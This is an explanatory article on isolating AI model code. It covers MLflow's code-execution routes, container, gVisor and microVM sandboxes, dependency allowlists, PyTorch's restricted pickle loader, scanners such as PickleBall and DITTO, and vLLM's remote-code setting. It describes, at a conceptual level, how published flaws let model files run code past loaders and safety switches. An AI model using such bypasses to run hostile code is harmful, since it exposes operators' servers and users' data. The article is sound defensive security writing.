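# Sandboxes and dependency allowlists for AI model code: what they isolate, how they fail and what they cost to maintain

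## How model code reaches a server, and what sandboxes and allowlists restrict

Serving an AI model means keeping it loaded on a machine and using it to answer requests. A serving engine, such as vLLM, does this. Most of a model consists of weights, the numbers produced by training, which software must read into memory and compute with. Much of that software comes from outside the organisation that owns the server. The model's author may have written a loader or put Python files in the same repository as the weights, and the model nearly always depends on third-party packages, sometimes hundreds of them. "Model code" means any code that runs because someone loads or serves a model.

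Sandboxes and allowlists are two common ways for operators to limit the damage such code can do. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes, networks and kernel functions code can reach while it runs. An allowlist (or whitelist) is a list of what the operator permits to load or install. The system checks it before code runs and refuses everything else. Careful operators want both, because an allowlist doesn't limit what a permitted package does, and a sandbox can still contain secrets that the code inside could steal.

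### From download to first answer

MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking, packaging and serving machine-learning models, is a convenient example because its format gathers most of the routes for model code into one folder. An MLflow model is a directory with a file called MLmodel at its root, which describes the rest. Suppose the model comes from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, and its author added some Python of their own. The folder then looks roughly like this:

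```
model/
├── MLmodel            names the module that loads the model
├── model.pkl          the saved model object
├── code/              the author's own Python files
├── requirements.txt   packages for pip, Python's installer
├── conda.yaml         the same for conda, plus the package source
└── python_env.yaml    Python version and build tools
```

A server can run outside code before the model folder arrives. Servers usually run models in a container, a set of isolated processes that share the host's kernel. Every container starts from an image, which is a packed file system with system libraries, a Python interpreter and often the serving engine. Whoever built the image chose the program that starts first, so an operator who uses an image from a public registry is running a stranger's code even if the model contains none.

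When an author saves a model, MLflow identifies the packages it needs and lists them in the requirements file. It installs them automatically when someone serves the model. The author can add to the list or replace it, and can also put a packaged library in the model folder and point the requirements file to it, though MLflow recommends this only for development. Installing a package often runs code, because a package that arrives as source has to be built on the receiving machine with its own build script. The package's main code runs later, when something imports it.

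Even files that only describe a model's environment have let commands run. One such file, python_env.yaml, lists the Python version and build tools. According to OSV's *MLflow Command Injection vulnerability* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, MLflow copied text from this file into a shell command while preparing the serving container in one deployment mode, so a list of dependencies could contain commands that the shell would run. MLflow 3.8.1 fixed the vulnerability, whose public identifier is CVE-2025-15379.

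Some deployments skip this step. MLflow's general loading function uses the packages already installed and adds none, but it prints a warning when their versions differ from those used in training. An operator who calls it directly is therefore responsible for choosing the packages.

MLflow then loads the model. The MLmodel file lists the model's "flavours", which are ways for other tools to read it, and names a loader module for the generic Python flavour. For an ordinary scikit-learn model, this is MLflow's own scikit-learn loader, but whoever makes the model controls the file and can name a different module. In September 2026 the security company HiddenLayer published an advisory on this vulnerability, CVE-2026-79721, which has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. HiddenLayer's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Attacker-Controlled loader_module* (2026) explains that MLflow imported whichever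 module the file named, including one supplied with the model, with no allowlist or trust check. Importing a Python module runs its code. The advisory lists every release since 0.0.1 as affected, which suggests that the problem lies in the format more than in a mistake in one version. MLflow's documentation presents the same mechanism as a feature. The model's code folder is added to Python's search path so that model authors can use their own helper modules.

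Code can also reach the server through the saved object in model.pkl. The file is a pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle can call functions while it loads. PyTorch, the deep-learning library, has a restricted loader that limits which functions such a file may call. MLflow offers an alternative, Models From Code, which stores a Python script instead of a pickle. Loading the model still runs that script, so anyone who accepts these models from strangers is running strangers' code.

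Finally, when a request arrives, the server runs the model's prediction function and returns an answer to the user. For a custom model, that function is also Python code written by the model's author, so outside code runs again with every request, now with access to users' data.

MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* gives the fullest list of these routes. It documents a setting, new in version 3.18.0, that blocks models that run their own code. The setting covers pickles, code folders and Models From Code, as well as less obvious cases such as Transformers models with a custom architecture and LlamaIndex models whose settings file names classes to construct. It also blocks every model that goes through the generic Python loader, because such a model names its own loading module. MLflow's standard serving command uses this loader for every model, so operators can't serve models with the command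 while the setting blocks them. The setting is permissive by default so that older deployments keep working.

### Which kernel answers

To open a file or send data, model code must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026) counts roughly 340 system calls in Linux, with tens of millions of lines of C behind them. A flaw in the code behind any one of these calls may let a program take over the machine, so it is useful to sort sandboxes by which kernel handles the calls.

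With checks inside the Python interpreter, the host's kernel handles the model code's system calls. The checks only decide whether the interpreter makes a call, and they run in the same process as the code they are supposed to restrict. Python's developers have advised against this design for years. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) gives the clearest account of why. It is the proposal that gave Python audit hooks, which are functions that Python calls whenever a program does something sensitive, such as importing a module. Every earlier attempt to sandbox CPython, the standard interpreter, had failed, and Dower's explanation was that Python needs for ordinary work the same powers that a sandbox has to take away from hostile code. For example, Python can't import modules from source without the ability to turn text into executable bytecode, but hostile code has too many indirect ways to reach that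 ability if it is left in.

Audit hooks are also unsuitable for a sandbox, according to the documentation of Python's *sys* module, because malicious code can trivially disable or bypass hooks that a program adds from Python. Developers must add security-sensitive hooks through the C interface before Python starts, and remove or closely monitor modules that can change arbitrary memory, such as ctypes. Python's *Security policy* does not count documented behaviour as a vulnerability, and that behaviour includes running code from pickles and writing to memory through ctypes. Someone who builds a sandbox inside the interpreter should therefore not expect Python's maintainers to fix an escape through ctypes, and will have to maintain the sandbox themselves.

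Victor Stinner wrote pysandbox, one of the failed attempts, and by 2016 was telling other Python developers that any sandbox inside CPython was "broken by design". Fijalkowski (2016) agreed in *Challenge*, a reply on the same mailing list, and recalled failing to talk Stinner out of the project at the start. Python Security, a set of notes on the language's security, advises putting CPython into a sandbox and never the reverse. Checks in the interpreter are still useful, though they stop careless code much better than hostile code. A hook can abort an operation, and it also leaves a record of what the code did, which Dower saw as the main purpose.

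Containers enforce the boundary outside Python, but the code inside them still makes system calls to the host's kernel. A container relies on namespaces, which give its processes their own view of files, processes and network interfaces, and on cgroups, which cap memory and processor use. Most also have a seccomp filter, a list of system calls that the kernel will accept from the process. Docker's default filter blocks around 40 to 50 calls and leaves about 300, all of which run in the kernel that every container on the machine shares. Flaws in the runtime that sets up containers can also let code escape. In January 2024, according to shayon.dev, a file handle left open by runc, the standard runtime, gave containers access to the host's files (CVE-2024-21626), and runc had three more escapes in 2025. To get one extra permission, operators sometimes run a container in privileged mode, which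 drops the seccomp filter and the device restrictions.

gVisor changes which kernel answers. It is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself so that few reach the host. Its main component, the Sentry, intercepts each call from the sandboxed code and carries it out with its own implementation, written in the memory-safe language Go. Say the code asks to open a file. The Sentry receives the request and turns to a separate process, the Gofer, which manages the container's file system and hands back an open file handle. The Sentry then reads through that handle. A real read on the host may well follow, but the Sentry makes it, and the sandboxed code never gets to choose the exact arguments that the host's kernel sees. Many kernel exploits depend on precisely that choice.

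The Sentry itself is also restricted. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, it may make only a short list of host calls, for things like timers and synchronisation, and in the strict configuration it cannot open files or create network sockets. Two options relax this, one for faster file access and one for using the host's network. The Sentry implements about 200 Linux calls but makes only about 70 to the host, according to shayon.dev. An attacker who wants to reach the host therefore needs one flaw in the Sentry and then another in the small part of the host that the Sentry can reach. gVisor has had flaws in the Sentry.

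Each intercepted call takes longer, which most affects programs that read and write a lot, and a program that needs a kernel feature missing from the Sentry will not work. Some of those features are left out deliberately because specialised interfaces tend to have unusual bugs. Snowflake, a data platform that moved its Python sandbox from a list of permitted system calls to gVisor, has had to manage both the slowdown and the incompatibilities in production.

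A microVM gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which hardware virtualisation separates from the host. The guest kernel handles the workload's system calls, so an attacker who breaks it gains control of only the guest. To reach the host, the attacker needs a flaw in the processor's virtualisation features or in the virtual machine monitor, the program that imitates disks and network cards for the guest. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, a service that offers both gVisor and microVMs, lists a fixed overhead of a quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory for each microVM. MicroVMs start there in one to two seconds, compared with under 200 milliseconds for gVisor.

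| Boundary | Kernel that answers the code | What an escape takes | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks inside Python | The host's | One way around the checks | Everything the process can touch |
| Container | The host's, behind a filter | One flaw in a permitted call or in the container runtime | The host's kernel and, through it, the other containers |
| gVisor | The Sentry | A flaw in the Sentry, then another in what it can reach | Hardware side channels, GPU drivers, network services |
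| MicroVM | The guest's own | A flaw in the virtual machine monitor or the hardware boundary | Hardware side channels, network services |

Sources disagree on whether the last row is more secure than the one above it. The site shayon.dev ranks microVMs as the strongest option for running arbitrary code. The gVisor developers, who have a stake in the answer, argue that using virtualisation hardware does little by itself to show that a sandbox is secure, because the code that emulates devices can be more complicated than a simple system call and often runs unsandboxed. Both sources agree that either technique exposes far less than a container does, and that seems the safer conclusion to act on.

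For AI models, the choice may depend on GPU support. Google Cloud supports GPUs under gVisor but not in its microVMs. That looks like a limit of the service, since its virtual machine monitor, Cloud Hypervisor, can pass a GPU through to a guest, according to shayon.dev. Using a GPU under gVisor reduces protection because the code can then reach the NVIDIA driver. gVisor still protects the Linux kernel, but it does not guard against all of the driver's flaws. Google tells customers not to let sandboxed workloads take turns on one GPU, because the chip does not fully isolate them from each other.

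All four boundaries also let sandboxed code use whatever network connections and files the operator has given it. A database that accepts the code's requests is outside the sandbox, and so are the drivers that attach storage, which may have privileged access to the host. On Google's service, a workload in gVisor cannot read the cluster metadata held on its machine, but one in a microVM, supposedly the stronger sandbox, can do so by default until the operator adds a network rule to block it. Code can also send every secret it can read to an outside server without escaping the sandbox, unless someone restricts egress, the traffic that leaves the environment.

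### What an allowlist can list

Six kinds of allowlist matter for model code, including those for egress. They differ in what they list, and therefore in what they fail to block.

The narrowest kind of allowlist specifies the functions or types that a model file may use. MLflow has one for skops, a pickle-free format for scikit-learn models. A model built only from standard parts usually loads as it is, but one that contains a custom class loads only if someone has added that class to a list of trusted types. Maintaining the list takes work because someone has to review each class, and adding whatever name appears in the error message provides no real protection. HiddenLayer criticized the loader module in MLmodel for having no such list.

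Lists of package names are the most familiar kind of allowlist. They keep out packages that nobody has looked at, including those whose names are one letter away from a popular package's. But allowing a name allows every release, past and future, so if an attacker takes over a listed project, the list will also allow the attacker's releases.

A pin fixes a dependency to one version, as in `scikit-learn==1.3.2`, so newer releases aren't installed until someone changes the number. A version number doesn't identify an exact file, though, because one version of a package may exist as several files for different platforms. A hash pin identifies the exact file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if the file is altered. A matching hash shows that the file is the one someone approved, but a file that was malicious when it was approved will still pass the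 check.

Hashes can also control which Python source files run. Dower's proposal included a second hook, which Python uses to open any file it will execute, so that an organisation can refuse scripts and modules without an approved hash. Pickles do not pass through this hook, because Python treats them as data. An operator could therefore approve every line of Python on a server and still load a model file that calls functions nobody reviewed.

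Another kind of allowlist restricts package sources. The conda.yaml in MLflow's example lists conda-forge, a public collection of packages, as its source, but an operator can require an internal package mirror instead. This is a server that fetches, stores and serves packages so that workloads need not contact public registries. The mirror also needs patching, as users of JFrog Artifactory found in 2026. Restricting sources does not block a bad package carried by an approved source.

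The last kind lists network destinations. A proxy, a relay that all outgoing traffic must pass through, can permit a few named domains, or the operator can give the sandbox no outside access at all. This is the only one of the six that still helps after hostile code has started to run. It conflicts with installing packages when a model starts up, because the server must then be able to reach a registry or a mirror. Operators who install everything into the image beforehand can block that access.

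### One approval, five packages

Lists of packages have a complication that makes them much longer than they first appear. The requirements file that MLflow shows for a simple scikit-learn model has three lines: MLflow itself, scikit-learn, and cloudpickle, an extended version of pickle. MLflow can also write a locked file, in which every package that the installer would fetch gets a line of its own. For scikit-learn alone, the additions in the example come to this:

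```
scikit-learn 1.3.2
├── numpy 1.24.3
├── scipy 1.11.4
│   └── numpy 1.24.3
├── joblib 1.3.2
└── threadpoolctl 3.2.0
```

The four packages below scikit-learn are transitive dependencies, meaning they are installed because another package needs them. The model's author may never have listed them. An allowlist with only scikit-learn on it cannot work, because scikit-learn will not run without NumPy, so all five packages need approval. All five run in the same process with the same access, so a hostile release of threadpoolctl, a small, little-known utility, could do as much harm as a hostile release of scikit-learn. NumPy and SciPy also consist largely of compiled code, which can make system calls without going through the Python interpreter, and this is another reason to keep the boundary outside the interpreter.

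A subtler weakness of the three-line file is that it pins scikit-learn to 1.3.2 but doesn't pin NumPy. Scikit-learn accepts a range of NumPy versions, and the installer picks one at install time. Two servers that install the same model a month apart can therefore run different code, even though no file that a reviewer would have read has changed.

Locking fixes this, but it is off by default and requires a separate tool, uv. If uv is missing, MLflow skips locking and uses the short list. MLflow works out the versions when the author saves the model, so they may differ from the ones the author tested unless the project already has a uv lock file for MLflow to copy. The locked lines in the example also pin only versions, not hashes. According to MLflow's documentation, a locked environment may be more rigid. In practice, a security fix for NumPy reaches the server only after somebody edits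 the list.

### Reach and upkeep

These controls differ, but they can be compared by asking what the code could still reach and who must keep the control current. Both questions also apply to each of the incidents that tested the controls between 2024 and 2026.

Without a sandbox, an MLflow model's code runs with the privileges of the process that loads the model, according to HiddenLayer. It can therefore reach whatever that process can, including users' requests, cloud credentials and other models on the same disk. A container or gVisor reduces this access only as far as the operator also limits the files, credentials and network routes available inside it.

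Keeping MLflow's safety switch effective takes work from MLflow's maintainers, PyTorch's maintainers, and whoever reads the release notes at the company that runs the server. An earlier version of the switch was meant to refuse pickles, but the developers had not added the check to every loader. The loader for statsmodels, a statistics library, still opened pickles when the switch was set to refuse them, until version 3.15.0 fixed this, according to SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE*. Version 3.18.0 added a broader setting that also refuses code folders and custom loaders. For compatibility, the old setting still refuses only pickles, so an operator who relies on it will keep running Python from model folders after upgrading, until they learn about the new setting and turn it on. With the new setting on, MLflow also requires PyTorch 2.10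 or later to open one of the pickle-free PyTorch formats, because the restricted loader in older releases has known flaws.

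## PyTorch's restricted loader: an allowlist for what a model file may call

PyTorch saves models as pickles by default, so opening a PyTorch file can run any function the file names. PyTorch's restricted loader, which users select with `weights_only=True`, runs only functions on an allowlist. No known attack succeeds by misusing those functions, but two flaws in the surrounding code have undermined the protection.

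### How a pickle calls functions

A pickle works like a small program. A simple interpreter in Python's pickle module carries out its instructions one by one. Most create ordinary values such as numbers, strings and lists. A few import a function or class by name, and others call it with arguments from the file.

Python needs these calls because it can't rebuild every object from plain values. A class can define a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and the arguments that recreate the object. Pickle writes both into the file when it saves the object and calls the function when it loads the file. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor (an array of numbers) whose data is stored in a separate file. The tensor's pickle names a function that reads that file.

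PyTorch works in a similar way. It saves a model as a ZIP archive that holds the raw numbers in files of their own, next to a pickle with the assembly instructions. For a single tensor of two rows and three columns, the pickle does roughly this:

```
import   collections.OrderedDict
call     OrderedDict()                         gives an empty dictionary
import   torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2
call     _rebuild_tensor_v2(numbers, 2 x 3)    gives a tensor
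set      dictionary["weight"] = tensor
stop     return the dictionary
```

Python's ordinary loader will import and call any function on the machine that a model file names, including those that run shell commands. An attacker therefore only has to change a function name in the file to run such a command before the user has seen the model.

### What the restricted loader permits

PyTorch introduced the restricted loader in version 1.13, in late 2022. It has its own interpreter for pickle instructions, which never imports a module because a file names it. If an instruction names a function or class that isn't on the loader's allowlist, loading stops with an error. The default allowlist, in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, includes the functions that rebuild tensors and containers such as OrderedDict. That is enough to load a state dict, a dictionary of a model's tensors by name, which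 PyTorch recommends saving instead of the whole model object.

At first users had to turn this mode on themselves. Version 2.4 of PyTorch began warning that the default would change. In November 2024 the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that the nightly test builds now used the restricted loader by default, and version 2.6 was the first stable release to do so. The announcement cited an incident at ByteDance in which, by its account, an intern attacked training on a large cluster, partly by planting code in checkpoints (saved copies of a model).

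PyTorch made the change knowing that it would break existing programs. State dicts of plain tensors still load, but whole model objects don't, and many files with NumPy arrays or custom classes need extra approval. A harmless example, adapted from PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, shows what happens:

```python
class MyTensor(torch.Tensor):
    pass

t = MyTensor(torch.randn(2, 3))
torch.save(t, "t.pt")

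torch.load("t.pt")        # fails: MyTensor is not on the list

with torch.serialization.safe_globals([MyTensor]):
    torch.load("t.pt")    # works
```

The last two lines approve the class, but only for the indented block. Another function, `add_safe_globals`, approves it until the program ends or clears the list of approved classes. PyTorch asks users to read the class's code first and make sure it is safe to use with a file from anyone, because once the class is approved, the loader may create objects of that class and set their contents. This check takes seconds for MyTensor, since the class adds nothing.

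Someone who trusts the file can also open it once, convert the contents to an ordinary tensor and save that, so the new file needs no exception. The remaining option is to set `weights_only=False`, which brings back ordinary pickle with all its risks. PyTorch's error message lists this option first. The message includes a warning that the file could then run arbitrary code and a statement that loading "will likely succeed", which makes the option tempting to someone trying to fix a broken server.

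Real models can need several approvals. PyTorch has a function that lists the unapproved names in a file, but it reads the file without loading it, so it misses types that are created only during loading, such as NumPy's number types. NumPy 1.25 also changed the name of the type for 32-bit floating-point numbers, so an approval written for a newer version may not work with an older one.

Some libraries approve the necessary classes for their users. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* documents a function that registers the classes needed by Megatron Core, its library for training large models. Kellas and colleagues found that the language-processing library flair instead switched the restriction off inside its own loading function. One of flair's models has been downloaded more than a million times, and anyone who follows its loading instructions loads it without the restriction, whatever PyTorch's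 default is. Operators can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` to keep the restriction on even when a library tries to switch it off, but then they have to approve any missing classes themselves.

### Two ways around the list

The more serious flaw, CVE-2025-32434, let a model file run commands even in restricted mode. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. The flaw appears to have arisen because PyTorch's loading function also accepted TorchScript files, which store program code with the weights, and passed them to a separate loader that didn't use the allowlist. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw by no longer passing TorchScript files to that loader in restricted mode.

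Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, noted in the advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), that people used the restricted mode because they knew ordinary loading was unsafe. The release that fixed the flaw also made this mode the default, so the flaw mainly affected careful users who had chosen the mode themselves.

Zhou also found the later flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the restricted loader didn't properly check some instructions or the sizes a file declared. It could apply a dictionary operation to an object that wasn't a dictionary, or accept a count of numbers that didn't match the data in the archive. Either mistake could corrupt memory and might let an attacker run code. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 and affects every version before 2.10.0. This explains why MLflow's new safety setting requires PyTorch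 2.10 for one of its formats.

As of 30 January 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no attacks using the later flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747*. Fixes can take a long time to reach users, though. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two releases of that Linux distribution as vulnerable. One of those packages, based on PyTorch 2.6.0, had the new default and the 2025 fix but not the 2026 one.

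TorchScript files bypassed the list and the memory errors were in the code that enforces it, so a longer review of the list would have caught neither flaw. PyTorch's documentation now warns that the mode doesn't protect against files that exhaust a machine's resources, that memory corruption may still be possible, and that an object that loads without trouble can cause corruption later in the user's own code. In March 2026, *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, 2026) reported that a related function, `torch.export.load`, could fall back to unrestricted pickle. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* advises users to sandbox models as well, and the loader's record supports that advice.

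### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

One fixed list can't suit every library. Kellas and colleagues studied Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, and found that in March 2025, 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model. They were able to examine 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 15.4% of these, at least one model needed a function or class that isn't on PyTorch's default list.

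The 15.4% doesn't apply to the whole 44.9%, because many of the other repositories also offer a safer format. Pickle may also be becoming less common among new models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) found it in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. That sample leaves out older repositories, so the two figures don't measure a fall from 45% to 9%. Old models also stay in use for years.

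PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, writes an allowlist for each library by analysing its source code. The program that saved a model is rarely public, but the library defines the model's class, and the class shows most of what a legitimate file should contain. PickleBall starts from that class and works through a queue of classes until it is empty. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and adds the types of its arguments to the queue. Otherwise it permits the class itself and queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes.

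Suppose a model class has one attribute, the tensor from the earlier example that reads its numbers from a separate file. The model class has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall adds the class to the list and queues the tensor class. The tensor class has a `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall adds the file-reading function. This produces two lists, one of what a file may import (the model class and the file-reading function) and one of what it may call (only the file-reading function).

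PickleBall enforces the lists through a replacement for Python's pickle module. When a file refers to something unlisted, the replacement creates an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. Twelve flair models loaded this way because their unlisted items were leftover training records that the models never used.

The team tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Earlier research on Hugging Face supplied 82 of the malicious models, and the team made the other two to get past scanners. A benign model passed only if it loaded and gave the same answer as without PickleBall. The team ran the same models through PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, which raise an alert instead of refusing to load a file.

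| Tool | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Benign models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 201 (79.8%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 (100%) | 157 (62.3%) |
| ModelScan | 75 (89.3%) | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 (52.4%) | 252 (100%) |

The two allowlists' perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because every malicious model in the set called some function that does not belong in a model file, and allowlists are designed to refuse such functions. Qin and colleagues later examined one of the 84 malicious models and concluded that it was harmless. The results on benign models are a better guide to which tool people could tolerate using.

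That share depends heavily on the library. PyTorch's loader accepted every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from those four. It loaded 17 of 18 flair models and 10 of 14 from PyAnnote, an audio library, but only 19 of 63 from two versions of YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. Kellas and colleagues blame the YOLO failures mostly on inconsistent names, since some files refer to a class by a shorter path than the library does. Qin and colleagues instead blame custom or potentially dangerous functions that these models use, in which case making the names consistent wouldn't be enough to load them.

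PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to write a policy for each library, and enforcing the policy added under 2% to the median loading time. Five of the 16 libraries first needed manual edits of roughly 10 to 100 lines each because the analysis software couldn't handle some Python features. Someone also has to rerun the analysis when a library changes. Kellas and colleagues would like library maintainers to run it for each release and publish the policy with the release.

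PickleBall can't stop an attack that uses only permitted functions, in an order or with arguments that nobody intended. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge this and know of no such attack. One may be possible, because their policies can allow much more than a model uses. The policy for sentence_transformers, a text library, allowed 1,087 imports and 61 calls, while the library's models imported five names and called two functions. PyTorch's list has the same weakness in principle, though Qin and colleagues knew of no working exploit against it in late 2026. PickleBall also relies on the installed library being safe, so it can't protect against an attacker who has taken it over.

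### Scanners and Fickling

Scanners inspect a file and report what they find, and the user decides whether to load it. They are the most widely used protection for pickle models, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), and Hugging Face runs several of them. Many rely on a denylist of known dangerous functions. Five of the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed in the PickleBall tests used functions not on its denylist. Another three brought in their harmful part from elsewhere during loading, so a scan of the original file couldn't detect it.

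Scanners also raise false alarms. Qin and colleagues ran three scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed none of the malicious models it could read but flagged 28.7% of the benign ones. ModelScan flagged only 4.9% of the benign models, but it missed 8.4% of the malicious models it scanned and failed to scan a fifth of the whole set. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the benign files "unsafe", and most of these were YOLO models that use `getattr`, a built-in Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Attackers can use `getattr` too, so a tool that checks only names must either flag these benign models or miss attacks that use the same function.

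Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, examines how a file uses each function. It simulates the pickle's instructions without running the risky ones, then passes the relevant steps to a language model, which classifies them as normal loading or not. DITTO caught all 92 malicious models and flagged 0.7% of the benign ones, but its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, it missed 24 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. DITTO is therefore promising for deciding which files deserve a closer look, but a poor replacement for a loader that refuses unlisted calls.

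Fickling, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, can scan pickle files or enforce an allowlist while they load. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes how the company built an allowlist for machine-learning models from 3,000 pickle files in top Hugging Face repositories. Its staff reviewed the files' imports by hand and kept only those that can't run code, read or change an object's attributes, reach other Python objects, or start another round of unpickling. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones.

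By contrast, Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.5% of benign models. This is probably because they tested its default list, which permits only a few built-in types, whereas Trail of Bits tested the machine-learning list. An operator who installs Fickling therefore needs to check which list is active. The 99% figure is probably somewhat too high, since the clean test files came from the same site as the files used to build the list. Trail of Bits' rules would also exclude `getattr`, so many YOLO models would need an exception from the user.

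### Who keeps the list, and a format without one

| Approach | Who maintains the list | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader | PyTorch's developers; users and libraries add their own classes | Models that use new classes |
| PickleBall | Library maintainers or users, by rerunning the analysis | Changes to the library |
| Fickling's machine-learning list | Trail of Bits; users add exceptions | Harmless models with unlisted imports |
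| Denylist scanners | The scanner's developers | Any newly discovered dangerous function |
| Safetensors | Nobody, as it needs no list | Nothing, but someone must convert old models |

For a server that loads strangers' files, an allowlist is a better choice than a denylist, even though it causes more complaints. An outdated allowlist usually causes a visible failure, because a good model won't load and somebody complains, while an outdated denylist lets a bad model through and there may be no sign of it.

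Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores tensors and nothing executable, so loading a file doesn't call functions that the file names. Trail of Bits recommends it over pickle even to users of its own tool. To convert a PyTorch model, an operator loads its state dict once and saves it as safetensors. If the original comes from a stranger, the operator should do that first load in a sandbox.

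Pickle files often remain after a model is converted to safetensors. Meta released Llama 3.1 with a pickle copy as well as safetensors files, and Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of newer models with an extra pickle that holds training settings. Operators therefore have to check which files their server opens. Safetensors files also don't include the code that turns the tensors into a working model. That code comes from an installed library or from Python files beside the weights, and the format doesn't restrict either.

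## vLLM's remote-code setting: a safety switch that needed repeated fixes

Some models come with Python files that a server must run before it can use the weights. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether those files may run. vLLM, a serving engine that relies on Transformers for part of the work of loading models, has the same setting. Three flaws made public between December 2025 and March 2026 caused vLLM to run a repository's code even though the operator had refused permission.

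### Why models ship Python

A library can load a model built from standard parts using only a configuration file that specifies settings such as the number of layers, because it already has the code for those parts. A model with a new design needs code that no library has yet. Its developers can wait for a library to add support, or they can publish the code alongside the weights so that people can use the model immediately. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration.

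The configuration file can contain an entry called `auto_map`, which names the Python class to load. For an invented model, the choice looks roughly like this:

```
config.json
└── auto_map: AutoModel → modeling_newmodel.NewModel

trust_remote_code=False    refuse to import modeling_newmodel.py
trust_remote_code=True     download the file, import it, create NewModel
```

If the operator agrees, the file runs with the full privileges of the process that loads the model. The setting is a single yes or no for all the Python in a repository, whereas PyTorch's restricted loader can allow some functions and refuse others. A yes covers every later upload unless the operator uses a separate setting to pin the repository to one revision. Siddiq and colleagues found that developers often confuse the two settings and think that choosing a revision also grants trust.

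### What a study of five model hubs found

In a study published in January 2026, Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories with custom code on five public hubs. They found 36,697 among 2.1 million on Hugging Face (1.74%). The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, and all 42 repositories on two small hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, contained custom code. On the larger hubs, the team counted any repository that had a "custom code" tag or a file with one of several typical names, so the total of about 46,000 may include some models that load without their own code.

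The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code grew from dozens a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. It then fell, and even August 2025, which the team describes as another surge, had 1,258. These are counts of repositories rather than downloads, so they give little indication of how often servers run such code.

The team then ran three code analysers to look for security problems in the 67,009 of 128,487 Python files that loading a model could reach. On Hugging Face, each analyser flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the repositories, but most of the findings were minor. About 78% of the alerts from one analyser, Bandit, concerned `assert` statements, ordinary checks that programmers leave in their code. Another, CodeQL, produced 34,132 warnings that a program compared secrets in an unsafe way. Many of these are probably false alarms, because language-model code constantly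 compares "tokens", meaning pieces of text, which a scanner can misclassify as login tokens. The third, Semgrep, found more relevant problems, mostly unsafe uses of pickle.

A search for known malware patterns matched 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format. The study therefore gives no sign that malicious remote code is common, though it can't rule it out because the search detects only known patterns. Siddiq and colleagues also tried scanners that Hugging Face uses. These found nothing in the code that runs during loading, but they mainly inspect saved objects such as pickles. As of October 2025, none of the five hubs ran custom code in a comprehensive sandbox.

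To learn how developers think about the risk, the team read 612 online discussions of the setting. Many people wanted a model to load but couldn't work out where to put the flag, or used a hosting platform that didn't allow remote code. Some refused to turn the setting on and edited copies of the model's files by hand. Others believed it only let the library read metadata. Some developers asked library maintainers to build the model's code into the library so nobody would need the setting.

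vLLM does this for many models. It has its own implementation files, which its maintainers review, so an operator can often serve a new model with remote code switched off. Two of the three flaws were in files written for particular models.

### Three paths around the setting

| Flaw | What ignored the setting | Affected versions | Fixed in | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | The configuration class for one model | Before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 | 1 December 2025 |
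| CVE-2026-22807 | The model registry | 0.10.1 to before 0.14.0 | 0.14.0 | Early 2026 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | Two model implementation files | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | 0.18.0 | 26 March 2026 |

CVE-2025-66448 was a flaw in the class that reads the configuration of Nemotron Nano VL, an NVIDIA model that handles images and text. According to *CVE-2025-66448 Detail*, a page in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the class fetched and ran whatever Python code `auto_map` named, regardless of the remote-code setting. The `auto_map` entry could point to a different repository, so someone who had read every file in the model's own repository might never have seen the code that ran.

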